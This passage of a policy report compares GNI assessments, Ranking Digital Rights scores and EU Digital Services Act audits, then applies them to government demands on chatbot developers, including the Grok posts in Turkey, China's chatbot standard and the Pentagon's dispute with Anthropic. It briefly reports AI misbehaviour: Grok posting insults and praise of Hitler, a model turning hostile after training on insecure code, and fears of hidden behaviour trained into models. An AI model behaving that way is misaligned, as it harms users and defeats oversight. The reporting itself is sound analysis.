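| Who does the work | A firm the company picks from GNI's list | RDR's researchers | A firm the company picks |
| Who pays | The company | Foundations and other donors | The company |
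| Evidence | Internal files and interviews | Public documents | Internal files, data and tests |
| Result | One overall verdict | A score out of 100 | A grade for each legal duty |
| Worst consequence | Loss of membership | Bad publicity | A fine, if the European Commission finds a breach |

### How Ranking Digital Rights scores a company

Researchers at Ranking Digital Rights read a company's transparency reports, privacy policies and guidelines for police, then answer a fixed list of questions about them. Foundations including Ford, Knight and MacArthur supported the method's development, according to the organization's *Corporate Accountability Index 2015 Research Indicators* (2015).

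Two of the indicators concern data demands. Ranking Digital Rights' *P10(a). Process for responding to government demands for user information* has seven questions, including whether the company explains how it handles court orders, demands from officials without a court order, and demands from foreign governments. The company should also state the legal basis on which it may comply, examine each demand before responding, promise to resist overbroad ones and give examples.

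Ranking Digital Rights' *P11(a). Data about government demands for user information* has ten questions about published figures. RDR wants a company to publish the number of demands from each country, the number of accounts affected, whether officials sought the content of messages, and how often the company complied. It also asks the company to list the types of demand it is legally barred from disclosing. A separate indicator covers the company's process for handling censorship demands.

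Amazon's 2020 result on the process indicator shows how the scoring works. Ranking Digital Rights answered "yes" to three of the seven questions, "partial" to three, and "no disclosure" to the last, which was about examples. Counting each "yes" as one point and each "partial" as half a point gives 4.5 out of 7, or 64%, the score Amazon received.

Ranking Digital Rights' *Vodafone Group Plc* gives the whole company a 2026 score of 39 out of 100. Vodafone scored 62 on governance, 24 on freedom of expression and 41 on privacy. The simple average of these is 42, so the categories are not weighted equally, presumably because they contain different numbers of indicators. RDR found that Vodafone explained well how it handles data demands, but that its figures on them were incomplete and it gave none on shutdown requests. Vodafone had also stopped stating the legal basis on which it may comply with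 censorship demands. It lost further points for leaving GNI, because RDR gives credit for outside oversight, and it fell from second place to fifth.

For Vodafone, Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) looked at the parent company's policies and at services in Britain. RDR's *Telecommunications companies* (2026) shows that Telenor's 2026 score similarly rests on its Norwegian services. These choices make companies easier to compare, but a score built this way would have revealed little about Telenor's subsidiary in Myanmar.

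### The 2025 and 2026 indexes

The latest index covers twelve telecom companies. According to Ranking Digital Rights' *Executive Summary* (2026), their average score was 34, up from 29 in 2022, and eight scored between 36 and 42. Telefónica came first, and Ooredoo, which is majority-owned by the Qatari government, came last with 14. MTN and Vodafone had both left GNI. GNI lists MTN among the companies that completed an assessment in 2025, so MTN probably left afterwards.

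Ndiwalana writes in *Telcos hang up on multistakeholder accountability to facilitate government demands* that half of the twelve telecom companies publish figures on data demands every year, but none reported any censorship demand that arrived through informal channels. América Móvil rose to first place for explaining its process, but did not publish how many censorship requests it received.

Ndiwalana, writing for RDR, warns that the scores can mislead. MTN came second overall and received a near-perfect score for explaining how it handles data demands, but it omits the figures on demands to its Iranian subsidiary. MTN argues that its 49% stake does not let it influence the subsidiary's decisions. That may excuse MTN for some of what the subsidiary does, but it doesn't explain the missing figures. MTN's first transparency report included them and showed more demands from Iran than from anywhere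 else, but MTN later replaced it with a version that left them out.

Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) last scored the big internet platforms in 2025. None of the fourteen companies scored above 50, and half published no figures on data demands, according to RDR's *Executive Summary* (2025). World Benchmarking Alliance's *Ranking Digital Rights Index* lists Microsoft at 50, Alphabet at 49 and Meta at 47. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent improved the most, mainly by publishing more about how they govern themselves, but they still disclosed nothing about government demands, according to RDR's *2025 RDR Index spotlights stagnation from Big Tech despite seismic shifts* (2025). Because a company's total score can rise for other reasons, readers interested in government demands need the individual indicators.

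### Yahoo's good scores

RDR published its first index in November 2015, six months after Yahoo's security team found the email scanner. The index ranked Yahoo second overall with 58%, first for telling users about demands for their data, and third for publishing figures on those demands. Five months after the press revealed the scanning, Ranking Digital Rights' *2017 Corporate Accountability Index* (2017) again gave Yahoo 58%, third among internet companies behind Google (65%) and Microsoft (62%).

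Both scores followed RDR's rules, which cover only what a company discloses. Yahoo had published a lot about ordinary demands and nothing about the scanner. RDR deducts points even where the law forbids disclosure, because it wants companies to campaign for better laws. But a company legally barred from publishing exact figures loses the same points whether it received no secret orders or searched every customer's mail.

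In 2015, RDR criticized Yahoo for giving users no way to encrypt the content of their email so that the company itself could not read it. Such encryption would have hidden the text of messages from Yahoo's scanner, though not the senders' names or subject lines. RDR's technical question about encryption was more relevant to the scanning than its questions about government demands.

Global Network Initiative's *GNI Companies Again Top Ranking Digital Rights 2017 Corporate Accountability Index* (2017) reports that GNI members Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and Facebook took the top four places among internet companies. GNI treated this as evidence that membership works, and RDR's director agreed that members had done more to build human rights into how they were run. The argument is partly circular if RDR already gave credit for membership in 2017, as it did when it marked Vodafone down in 2026.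 GNI and RDR also both rated Yahoo well without being able to see the scanning, so their agreement doesn't make either judgement more reliable on that point.

RDR's method also needs no company's permission, and anyone can check a score against the documents. It shows when companies stop publishing information, as MTN did with its Iranian figures. X, formerly Twitter, published no transparency report in 2022 or 2023 and removed many of its older ones, and RDR recorded the largest fall in score in the history of the index. But RDR cannot make a company respond. Access Now sent follow-up letters to the ranked companies, and by 20 October only Meta and Microsoft had replied.

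### Standards for chatbots, but no scores

Ranking Digital Rights has also written *Preliminary Standards for Generative AI* for companies that offer chatbots and image generators to the public. Under these standards, a company should disclose what access governments have to its users' information and regularly publish figures on it. The figures should include cases in which the company reports a user to the authorities without being asked, for example to prevent a suicide. This is useful because a count of incoming demands would miss those reports.

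Under the standards, companies should also explain any further training or other changes they made to the underlying model, and commission independent audits of its effects on users' rights. The standards contain no question about whether a government asked for a change.

Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) turned the standards into draft indicators and planned to publish a scorecard in autumn 2023, according to its *Generative AI Accountability Indicators* (2023). Neither of the indexes RDR has published since then scores OpenAI or Anthropic. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta receive scores, but as platform companies.

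### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act sets rules for online services in the EU, with extra duties for platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users there. Under Article 37, each must hire an independent auditor at least once a year, as DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) explains. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but the Act forbids a fee that depends on the result and bars a firm from auditing the same company for more than ten years in a row. The company must also give the auditor access to relevant data and premises, which GNI's assessors have no right to demand.

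The auditor checks each of the company's duties, including those on terms of service, complaints about illegal content, transparency reports and access to data for researchers. The broadest duties, in Articles 34 and 35, require a platform to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" it creates, such as harm to elections, public security or fundamental rights.

For each duty, the auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative opinion. The auditor must include recommendations with either of the last two. The company then publishes the report, with confidential passages removed, and a statement of which recommendations it will follow.

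Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that auditors examined nineteen services in 2024 and reached at least one negative conclusion about every service except Wikipedia. GNI's board, by contrast, gave all eleven companies a favourable verdict in 2021/22. This comparison makes the EU audits look a little stricter than they are, because an auditor who grades dozens of separate duties has many more chances to find a failure.

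KPMG's *2024/2025 Digital Services Act Audit Report Analysis* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits. The share of positive opinions rose from 72% to 79%, positive opinions with comments fell from 17% to 15%, and negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. KPMG, which carries out some of these audits, calls this a steady improvement. But the three figures add up to 100% in each round, so they appear to leave out duties on which the auditor gave no opinion. If an auditor gives no opinion on a duty it rated negative the year before, the share of negatives falls even if the platform has changed nothing.

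### X replaces its auditor

*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one of the nineteen to give negative opinions on systemic risk duties. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system, content moderation and advertising affected systemic risks. X told FTI that it had a separate assessment of risks from its use of data, but never provided it.

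X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. It argued that the European Commission was already investigating the same duties and might interpret them differently. For the next audit it hired another firm, BDO, which gave no opinion on any duty under investigation.

The auditors withhold their judgement on the duties where the Commission already suspects a problem. In doing so, BDO was following guidance from an industry group that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The group says the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor has not seen. This reason is weak, because an auditor can give an opinion on the evidence it has and state that the opinion is limited to that evidence. Albert suspects that the firms also fear liability if the Commission later disagrees with them.

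X changed auditors just after rejecting its previous auditor's main findings, while the other platforms, apart from AliExpress, kept theirs. The change could still have had an innocent explanation, since other EU rules require companies to rotate auditors. At GNI, another member could have objected to the new firm.

Albert's wider criticism is that most auditors only checked whether platforms had procedures and paperwork for assessing risk. The Act requires a platform to assess risks before launching any feature that is likely to have a critical impact on them. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer rules on when to do this, but did not say that any particular launch should have been assessed. In their defence, the duties were new and nobody had settled how much risk was too much. Still, looking for launches that were not assessed is the kind of check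 that might have exposed Google's Dragonfly project.

The Commission does not rely entirely on auditors for enforcement. On 5 December 2025, it fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules, based on its own investigation.

### Government orders and ChatGPT

These audits mostly do not cover government orders. The Act deals with orders to remove illegal content in Article 9 and orders to provide information about users in Article 10. Both articles are in Chapter II, but Article 37 limits the audit to Chapter III and to certain codes of conduct and crisis protocols.

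The auditor checks the company's transparency reports. Article 15 of the Digital Services Act requires these reports to include the number of orders from EU member states and how long the company typically took to act on them. It does not cover orders from the United States or China. An auditor could therefore discover that a platform had miscounted French orders, but would not ask whether the platform should have challenged them. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* lists transparency reporting among the areas where many platforms fall short.

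Article 36 is an exception. In a serious crisis, it lets the Commission require a platform to take measures against its own contribution to the threat. This duty is in Chapter III, so an auditor would check whether the platform had obeyed. GNI's assessor would also ask whether the company had examined the demand and objected to anything excessive.

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, which brought it under the stricter rules of the Digital Services Act. OpenAI must comply by January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to be designated and had a reported 159 million monthly users in the EU, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026). In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation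 Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect many questions about the decision to remain open until the Commission starts supervising the service, including how far an audit of a search engine will cover conversations that involve no web search.

The first platforms came under the rules in April 2023 and published their audits at the end of 2024. On a similar timetable, ChatGPT's first audit would appear in spring 2028.

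### What each could add for an AI developer

RDR's questions about data demands would need few changes for a chatbot company, and researchers could apply them to the reports that some AI developers already publish. Comparing the results from year to year may be most useful, because it would show when a developer deletes a promise to notify users or stops reporting demands from one country. An assessor with access to the developer's files could then examine that change as a case study.

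The EU's risk assessments give auditors an indirect way to examine modification demands. Suppose a foreign government persuades OpenAI to change how ChatGPT describes an election, and users in the EU receive the same version. OpenAI would have to assess the effects on elections and free expression in the EU, whatever the reason for the change. The auditor could ask for that assessment without having seen the government's request, but only if the auditor learned of the change and the change affected the part of ChatGPT that the Act covers.

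Separate grades would also let GNI give no opinion on demands that its assessors cannot legally see, such as the US national security orders missing from its 2014 assessments. This would be much easier to justify than the gap EU auditors leave when they decline to give an opinion on a duty they could have examined.

Legally required audits have a drawback when they examine how companies respond to government pressure. The Commission writes the guidance for platforms, enforces the Act and can make its own demands in a crisis. It has strong reason to find out whether OpenAI gave in to Washington or Beijing, but less reason to look for cases in which OpenAI gave in too readily to the EU. GNI's board includes companies and civil society groups but no governments, so it can judge both kinds of case, though it cannot make OpenAI take part.

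## Government requests for chatbot records and for changes to chatbot answers

OpenAI and Anthropic publish counts of government requests for user data, much as Google and Microsoft do. OpenAI and Anthropic's reports do not count requests to change what a model says. Governments now make both kinds of request, but the Global Network Initiative (GNI) designed its assessment with requests for user data in mind.

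### The published figures

Chatbot developers receive few government requests for user records for companies of their size, but OpenAI's total is rising fast. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 794 requests for January to June 2026. The company received 71 in the second half of 2024. Of the 794 requests, 620 were for non-content data, such as a user's name, email address and payment details, which police usually obtain with a subpoena. Another 146 were for content, which includes what the user typed or uploaded and what the model answered. The remaining 28 were emergency requests, where the company may disclose data to prevent death or serious injury.

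OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* shows how often the company handed over data from July to December 2025. Anthropic's *Government Requests Report* covers the same months. The headline figures for 2026 don't show how often OpenAI handed over data.

| July–December 2025 | Requests | Requests where the company gave data | Share | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, non-content | 224 | 146 | 65% | 307 |
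| OpenAI, content | 75 | 62 | 83% | 84 |
| OpenAI, emergency | 10 | 1 | 10% | 1 |
| Anthropic, non-content | 20 | 7 | 35% | 55 |
| Anthropic, content | 2 | 2 | 100% | 8 |
| Anthropic, emergency | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

The last column mixes two measures. OpenAI counts the accounts whose data it disclosed. Anthropic appears to count every account a request covered, because it lists 29 accounts under "preservation requests", which require it to keep data but not to disclose it. Readers cannot tell from Anthropic's table how many users' data it disclosed to governments.

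OpenAI gave data in 68% of cases in late 2025, down from 76% a year earlier. The drop could mean that its lawyers had become stricter, or that more police forces were sending defective paperwork or asking about accounts that didn't exist. Neither company's table gives reasons for refusals, and a request that the company cut down to a single email address counts the same as one it met in full. The tables also don't show which countries asked, how many requests came with a non-disclosure order, how many users the company notified or how often it went to court. Telenor's yearly percentages in Myanmar hid when it stopped refusing requests, and these tables could hide something similar.

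Companies report national security orders separately, as ranges. US law lets them give either a recent figure in a wide range or an older one in a narrower range. OpenAI chose the first option and reports 0–249 orders affecting 0–249 accounts for the second half of 2025. Anthropic chose the second and reports 0–99 orders targeting 0–99 accounts for the whole of 2024. The account figures set an upper limit, but it may be misleading, because an order like the one Yahoo received, to search everyone's messages for a string of characters, might not target any account.

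Much more information reaches the authorities through companies' own reports than through government requests. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for child abuse reports, which passes them to the police. That is about 160 for every government request it received. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) lists 15,079 for the same months, most of them for files that matched known abuse images. US law requires companies to report such material when they find it. The Global Network Initiative's *Implementation Guidelines* deliberately do not seek to change members' role in efforts against child exploitation. This is reasonable for known images, but it fits less well if developers start to report users for what they confide to a chatbot, because an assessor would have no government demand to examine.

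### A warrant for whoever typed two prompts

*DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant* (Brewster, 2025) reported that a court in Maine had unsealed the first known federal warrant for a ChatGPT user's data in October 2025. Homeland Security Investigations, a US federal agency, had been trying since 2019 to identify a man suspected of running child abuse sites on the dark web. While chatting with an undercover agent, the man mentioned that he used ChatGPT and pasted in some of his prompts and the answers. According to heise online's *Precedent*, he asked in one prompt what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*, and another prompt produced a poem in the style of Donald Trump about the song "Y.M.C.A."

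The agents had no name or email address to give OpenAI, so they identified the account by its prompts and answers. They asked for the user's name, address, payment data and other ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI replied with a spreadsheet, whose contents are not public.

Abdalla writes that the request helped to solve the case, but according to heise online, it turned out to be unnecessary. The suspect had told the agent that he had lived in Germany for seven years, that his father had served in Afghanistan and that he was having medical examinations. These details were enough to lead investigators to a former worker at a US air base.

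In *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (2025), Stanford legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn considers the warrant properly limited. She points out that the agents had good grounds to link the user to the sites, and that long, peculiar answers were very unlikely to match anyone else. By comparison, a warrant for everyone who searched for the address of a burned house would identify party guests and a pizza courier as well as the arsonist.

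The request for the suspect's other conversations is more debatable. His name and payment data would have been enough to identify him, though his conversations might have contained evidence. An assessor with access to the file could check whether OpenAI's lawyers considered supplying the identifying data before the conversations.

The assessor could also ask how OpenAI applied its policy at the time, which required a request to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue". The warrant identified an account only in that OpenAI could find it by searching what people had typed. If a future prompt matches four hundred accounts, the same search will identify all of them. Pfefferkorn asks how far back OpenAI can search, whether it would resist a warrant based on prompts about protest or abortion, and whether it has ever fought a gag order. A few engineers and lawyers could answer most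 of these questions, and a GNI assessor would normally interview them.

OpenAI has since adopted a standard close to GNI's. In its *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026), it promises to disclose user data only in emergencies or under legal process consistent with "international human rights laws, principles, and norms". No GNI assessor checks whether OpenAI keeps this promise.

Company policies matter more than usual here because the law is unsettled. *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) argues that prompts and answers are the contents of communications under the US Stored Communications Act, so police need a warrant to get them. The agents in Maine cited that act, though Pfefferkorn acknowledges they may just have copied the wording from an email warrant. The FBI also obtained a warrant for a known suspect's conversations with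 xAI's chatbot Grok, according to Court Watch's *FBI Got Grok to Hand Over Prompts Used to Create Nonconsensual Porn*. But xAI's policy mentions "a subpoena, court order, or warrant" without saying which it requires for content. An assessor should object to this omission because US agencies can often issue a subpoena without asking a judge.

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Chatrie v. United States* that police conduct a search when they obtain a person's phone location history from a company. The case concerned a geofence warrant, which covers everyone who was near a certain place at a certain time. The justices left a lower court to decide whether this warrant was reasonable (Wisconsin State Public Defender, *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy*, 2026). Warrants to identify who entered a particular chatbot prompt will probably raise the same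 dispute.

Geofence warrants had grown to more than a quarter of all the warrants Google received in the US, so without waiting for the courts, it changed how it stored location data and could no longer answer them. An AI developer could similarly delete conversations sooner or encrypt them so that its own staff cannot read them. Participants in GNI's discussion noted that this would make it harder to personalise answers and catch misuse, because developers use stored conversations for both. Developers also can't always make this decision themselves. In May 2025 a judge in a copyright suit ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that users had deleted, and it had to do so until September.

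### Turkey and the posts by Grok

Grok answers questions publicly on the social network X. In early July 2025, xAI added a line to Grok's hidden instructions telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days, Grok was insulting President Erdoğan, his late mother and the founder of the Turkish republic in replies to Turkish users.

Ankara's chief prosecutor opened a criminal investigation, and on 9 July a court used Turkey's internet law to order internet providers and the platform to block the content. The authorities had identified about fifty posts. In Turkey, insulting the president carries up to four years in prison, and the European Court of Human Rights held in 2021 that this offence was incompatible with freedom of expression. A company applying GNI's test would therefore have had good grounds to contest at least the part of the order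 that protected President Erdoğan.

The order concerned posts, so X could comply by hiding fifty of them in Turkey. Meanwhile, on 8 July, xAI had deleted the line about politically incorrect claims and said it would screen Grok's posts for hate speech before they appeared. These changes applied in every country and had an obvious cause other than Turkey, since Grok had been praising Hitler in English that same week.

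xAI publishes Grok's instructions, so outsiders could see that the line had been removed. If a developer kept its instructions private, an assessor reading the file on the same Turkish case would find only a court order and a list of posts. The removal, which did the most to change Grok's answers to Turks, would be recorded in an engineering log with a different reason, and the assessor would have to decide whether to believe that reason.

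### What retraining does that removal does not

When a platform removes a post at a government's request, it hides one item, usually in one country. It can put a notice in the post's place and log the removal. If a court later reverses the order, the platform restores the post.

A filter limited to one country works nearly the same way. It blocks the banned subject only for users who appear to be in that country, and everyone else gets the ordinary answer from the same model. The developer can count the blocks and tell affected users which law caused them.

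When a developer retrains a model to satisfy a government, the model's answers may omit a massacre or repeat a ministry's view, with no sign to the user that they were ever different. The developer has no list of affected answers, because the model writes each one anew. Developers also normally run the same weights for all their customers, so a change made for the Turkish government would also affect users in Canada, unless the developer pays to run a separate version for Turkey.

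Training a model to avoid one political subject may also affect its answers on others. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on a few thousand examples of insecure computer code, and it began to give hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. Political training may have a less dramatic effect, but a developer can't assume that it will affect only the intended subject.

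Filters are crude, and people can evade them by appearing to be in another country. They can block a model's answers but can't make it argue for a government's position, so a government that wants a chatbot to give its version of history will want training or hidden instructions.

Comparing a model with its older version would show an assessor what had changed, but not why. The Future of Free Speech's *That Violates My Policies* (2025) notes that some models had become more open by April 2025, after the group's earlier work found that vague rules often led to undue restrictions. Developers often adjust political answers for their own reasons. To link a change to a government, the assessor would need the training examples, the instructions to the people who rated answers, and the messages requesting the change.

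### China's examination for chatbots

China regulates AI models before the public can use them. Under rules in force since August 2023, generative AI services for the public must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites subversion or harms national unity. A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register. A company that later discovers illegal output must stop it, report it and fix the cause, which the rules say it can do by training the model further. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #33 Building an International AI Cooperation Ecosystem* (2025) quotes a Chinese official's figure of more than 430 registered models by June 2025.

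A technical standard issued in February 2024 turned the political requirements into pass marks:

- The company checks at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable.
- It writes at least 2,000 test questions. In a random sample of 1,000, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- It writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample.
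- It writes at least 500 more that the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and heroes. The model may refuse no more than 5% of a sample.

The last requirement means a developer can't pass by making its chatbot decline to discuss China, because the chatbot has to give acceptable answers about the country's political system.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is an example of how companies comply. When foreign users asked its chatbot about sensitive subjects in January 2025, it sometimes began a frank answer, which a filter then replaced with a refusal. DeepSeek also publishes its model's weights, and people who ran the model on their own computers, without the filter, still got refusals and official phrases on some subjects. These came from training, so anyone who downloaded the weights, in any country, got them too. In February 2025 the American company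 Perplexity released a version that it had retrained to answer such questions, which it could do only because the weights were public.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their chatbots in China, so they would have to accept the rules to enter the market, as Google would have had to accept censorship to launch its Dragonfly search engine there. Even DeepSeek may never have received an order about a particular answer, because the standard already specified what to teach the model.

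### The US order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It directs federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to be accurate and open about uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order's main example of a dogma to avoid is diversity, equity and inclusion.

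The order is enforced through agency contracts. If an agency cancels a contract because a model violates the principles, the developer pays to remove the model. The order does not apply to private sales, and developers can comply largely by disclosure, for example by showing an agency the model's hidden instructions or test results. The White House budget office issued guidance on the order in December 2025.

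A government may choose what software its staff use, and nobody has a right to sell the government a chatbot. The order is therefore far milder than China's rules. It is weak on the legality part of GNI's test, because "ideological dogmas" is too vague for a developer to know which answers would lose it a contract. A cautious developer might change its model more than the order requires. It might also make the change for all its customers, since maintaining one model is cheaper than maintaining two.

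It is hard to tell whether that happened. OpenAI published a test of political bias in its models in October 2025, and Anthropic published one in November. Anthropic explained that it uses both hidden instructions and training to make its model Claude even-handed, but didn't mention the executive order. Both companies also had other reasons to want even-handed models. Users of all political views dislike being lectured, and even-handedness is a good aim in itself. OpenAI's published rules for its models already called for neutrality before the order existed. Still, an assessor could usefully ask whether anyone at either company proposed a change in order to keep federal customers. This matters more when the customer is the Pentagon and wants fewer refusals.

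### Which of GNI's questions would work

Nearly all the questions in the Global Network Initiative's (GNI) *Assessment Toolkit* (2024) would work for chatbot records. An assessor could ask OpenAI the questions on legal process, narrow interpretation, record-keeping and notice to users without rewording them. The question about limiting the risks of storing personal data needs a longer answer than the suggested 100 words, since it now covers the most effective protection a developer has. GNI would also need to ask what the company can search for in users' conversations and whether it has ever searched all of them at an official's request.

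Sampling is less of a problem at Anthropic than at Google or Meta, because Anthropic received 22 requests for data in six months and an assessor could read them all.

How well the assessment fits a demand to change chatbot answers depends on the form the demand takes. Turkey's court order is the kind of demand that GNI had in mind, with a named authority, a legal basis and a list of items. The questions about written orders and court challenges apply to it directly.

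One existing guideline requires members to interpret a government's jurisdiction narrowly when they restrict expression. This is probably stricter for AI developers than its drafters realised. A developer that retrains its only model to satisfy one country fails this test almost by definition, because the change affects users everywhere. A filter could pass if it applied only in that country.

The rule on notice works badly for retrained models. GNI members must tell users when they have blocked "specific content" because of a government, but retraining leaves no specific content to identify, and a developer could truthfully say that it had removed nothing. GNI would have to ask for a general notice that a government's requirements had shaped the model's answers on a given subject.

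The questions about recording and answering demands would not cover China's standard or the American purchasing order, because neither is a request about a particular answer. Two less prominent provisions might cover them. The Guidelines tell members not to enter voluntary agreements that require them to limit users' expression in ways that breach the principles, and a federal contract is a voluntary agreement. The Toolkit also asks how the company checks for human rights risks when it makes "substantial changes in existing products". A developer that retrains a model on political subjects has arguably made such a change, regardless of who asked for it, and the assessor can request the risk review without first finding a demand. But developers update their models many times a year, and GNI has not settled how large a change must be to count.

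## The Pentagon's demands on Anthropic and OpenAI

The order on "woke AI" lets a federal agency cancel a contract if a model breaks the order's neutrality rules. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, went much further and used a contract to press Anthropic to drop its last two limits on military use of its model Claude. When Anthropic refused, the department labelled the company a risk to national security. The department had also asked OpenAI for a version of its model that would rarely refuse an instruction, according to documents that became public in September.

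Outsiders know about both cases mainly because of lawsuits. Anthropic's lawsuits put its negotiating emails on the court record, and a news site's lawsuit forced the release of OpenAI's contract documents.

### Claude Gov and its two limits

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic makes for national security customers. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California explains how these models differ from the commercial version of Claude.

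Anthropic protects commercial Claude in three ways. It trains the model to follow human values, runs safeguards that detect harmful use and can sometimes intervene, and requires customers to accept a usage policy. Claude Gov's safeguard scores prompts for risk but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The usage policy for the department is also looser. It permits foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but has always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (roughly, weapons that choose and attack people without a human decision).

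Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing these two limits, so the two sides were fighting over a promise that Anthropic could not check. Once it supplies a model for the department's systems, it cannot read the prompts or switch the model off, much like Nokia with its customers' interception systems. When Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used the company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

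The limits did not initially worry the department. While they were in force, it granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". This was an access demand, because it concerned what the state could do with the model and did not require Anthropic to retrain it. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

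Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract wording from 4 December to 4 March. On weapons, Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough and that a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

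With that last argument, Anthropic asked the department to accept a limit that Congress had not imposed. Officials could fairly object that a supplier was making policy. The Global Network Initiative (GNI) would see less of a problem, since it expects companies to respect international human rights standards even where domestic law is weaker. An assessor might have asked why the limit protected only Americans. Foreigners have a right to privacy too, and GNI said in 2013 that American surveillance reform should cover them.

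GNI's principles would not have helped with the other limit, on autonomous weapons, because they cover free expression and privacy. The main objection to autonomous weapons is that they may kill the wrong people.

### The threats and the label

On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every AI contract. He met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's abilities and called the company's concerns understandable, but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree.

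He made two alternative threats. The department could label Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which would exclude it from military systems and stop other agencies and the department's partners from working with it. Or it could obtain Claude without the limits by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential.

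Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He had already offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the department and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company was unhelpful. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the label and forbade any company that did business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed this wider ban.

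The formal justification came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk assessment on 2 March, Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and said, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic's agreement with the department was worth at most $200 million over two years. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", and more than a hundred business customers contacted it in alarm. The department could refuse to buy, as any customer can, but it could also threaten Anthropic's sales to other customers.

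Justice Department lawyers later described a narrower supply chain risk designation than the one Hegseth had announced. Contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

### The department's reasons

The department held that elected leaders and their officials, acting within the law, decide how the military fights. A supplier that keeps a say over lawful operations makes them harder to plan. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders told the department in a meeting on 4 December that it would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to a limit. The court described the same remark as an offer to allow exceptions. Both descriptions can be right, but a commander in the middle of an operation would have good reason to dislike the offer.

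In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) makes a similar case on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. He accepts that courts may review national security decisions and that a company may criticise the government, but he objects to a supplier of critical technology reserving control over lawful military uses.

Michael also cited an Anthropic executive's question about a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael took the question as a sign that Anthropic might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that he had misunderstood. Amodei had told the department before the label that the company did not object to that use.

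The department's technical argument changed during the litigation. Michael at first warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. The government did not challenge Anthropic's evidence that it had no such access, and then said its real concern was that a hostile supplier could train hidden behaviour into future versions.

That concern is reasonable. The department and its cloud providers test each new version before using it, but they can find only the behaviour they think to test for. However, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other opaque AI model. Its reason for singling out Anthropic was therefore that it distrusted the company, and its evidence was largely what Anthropic had said during the dispute.

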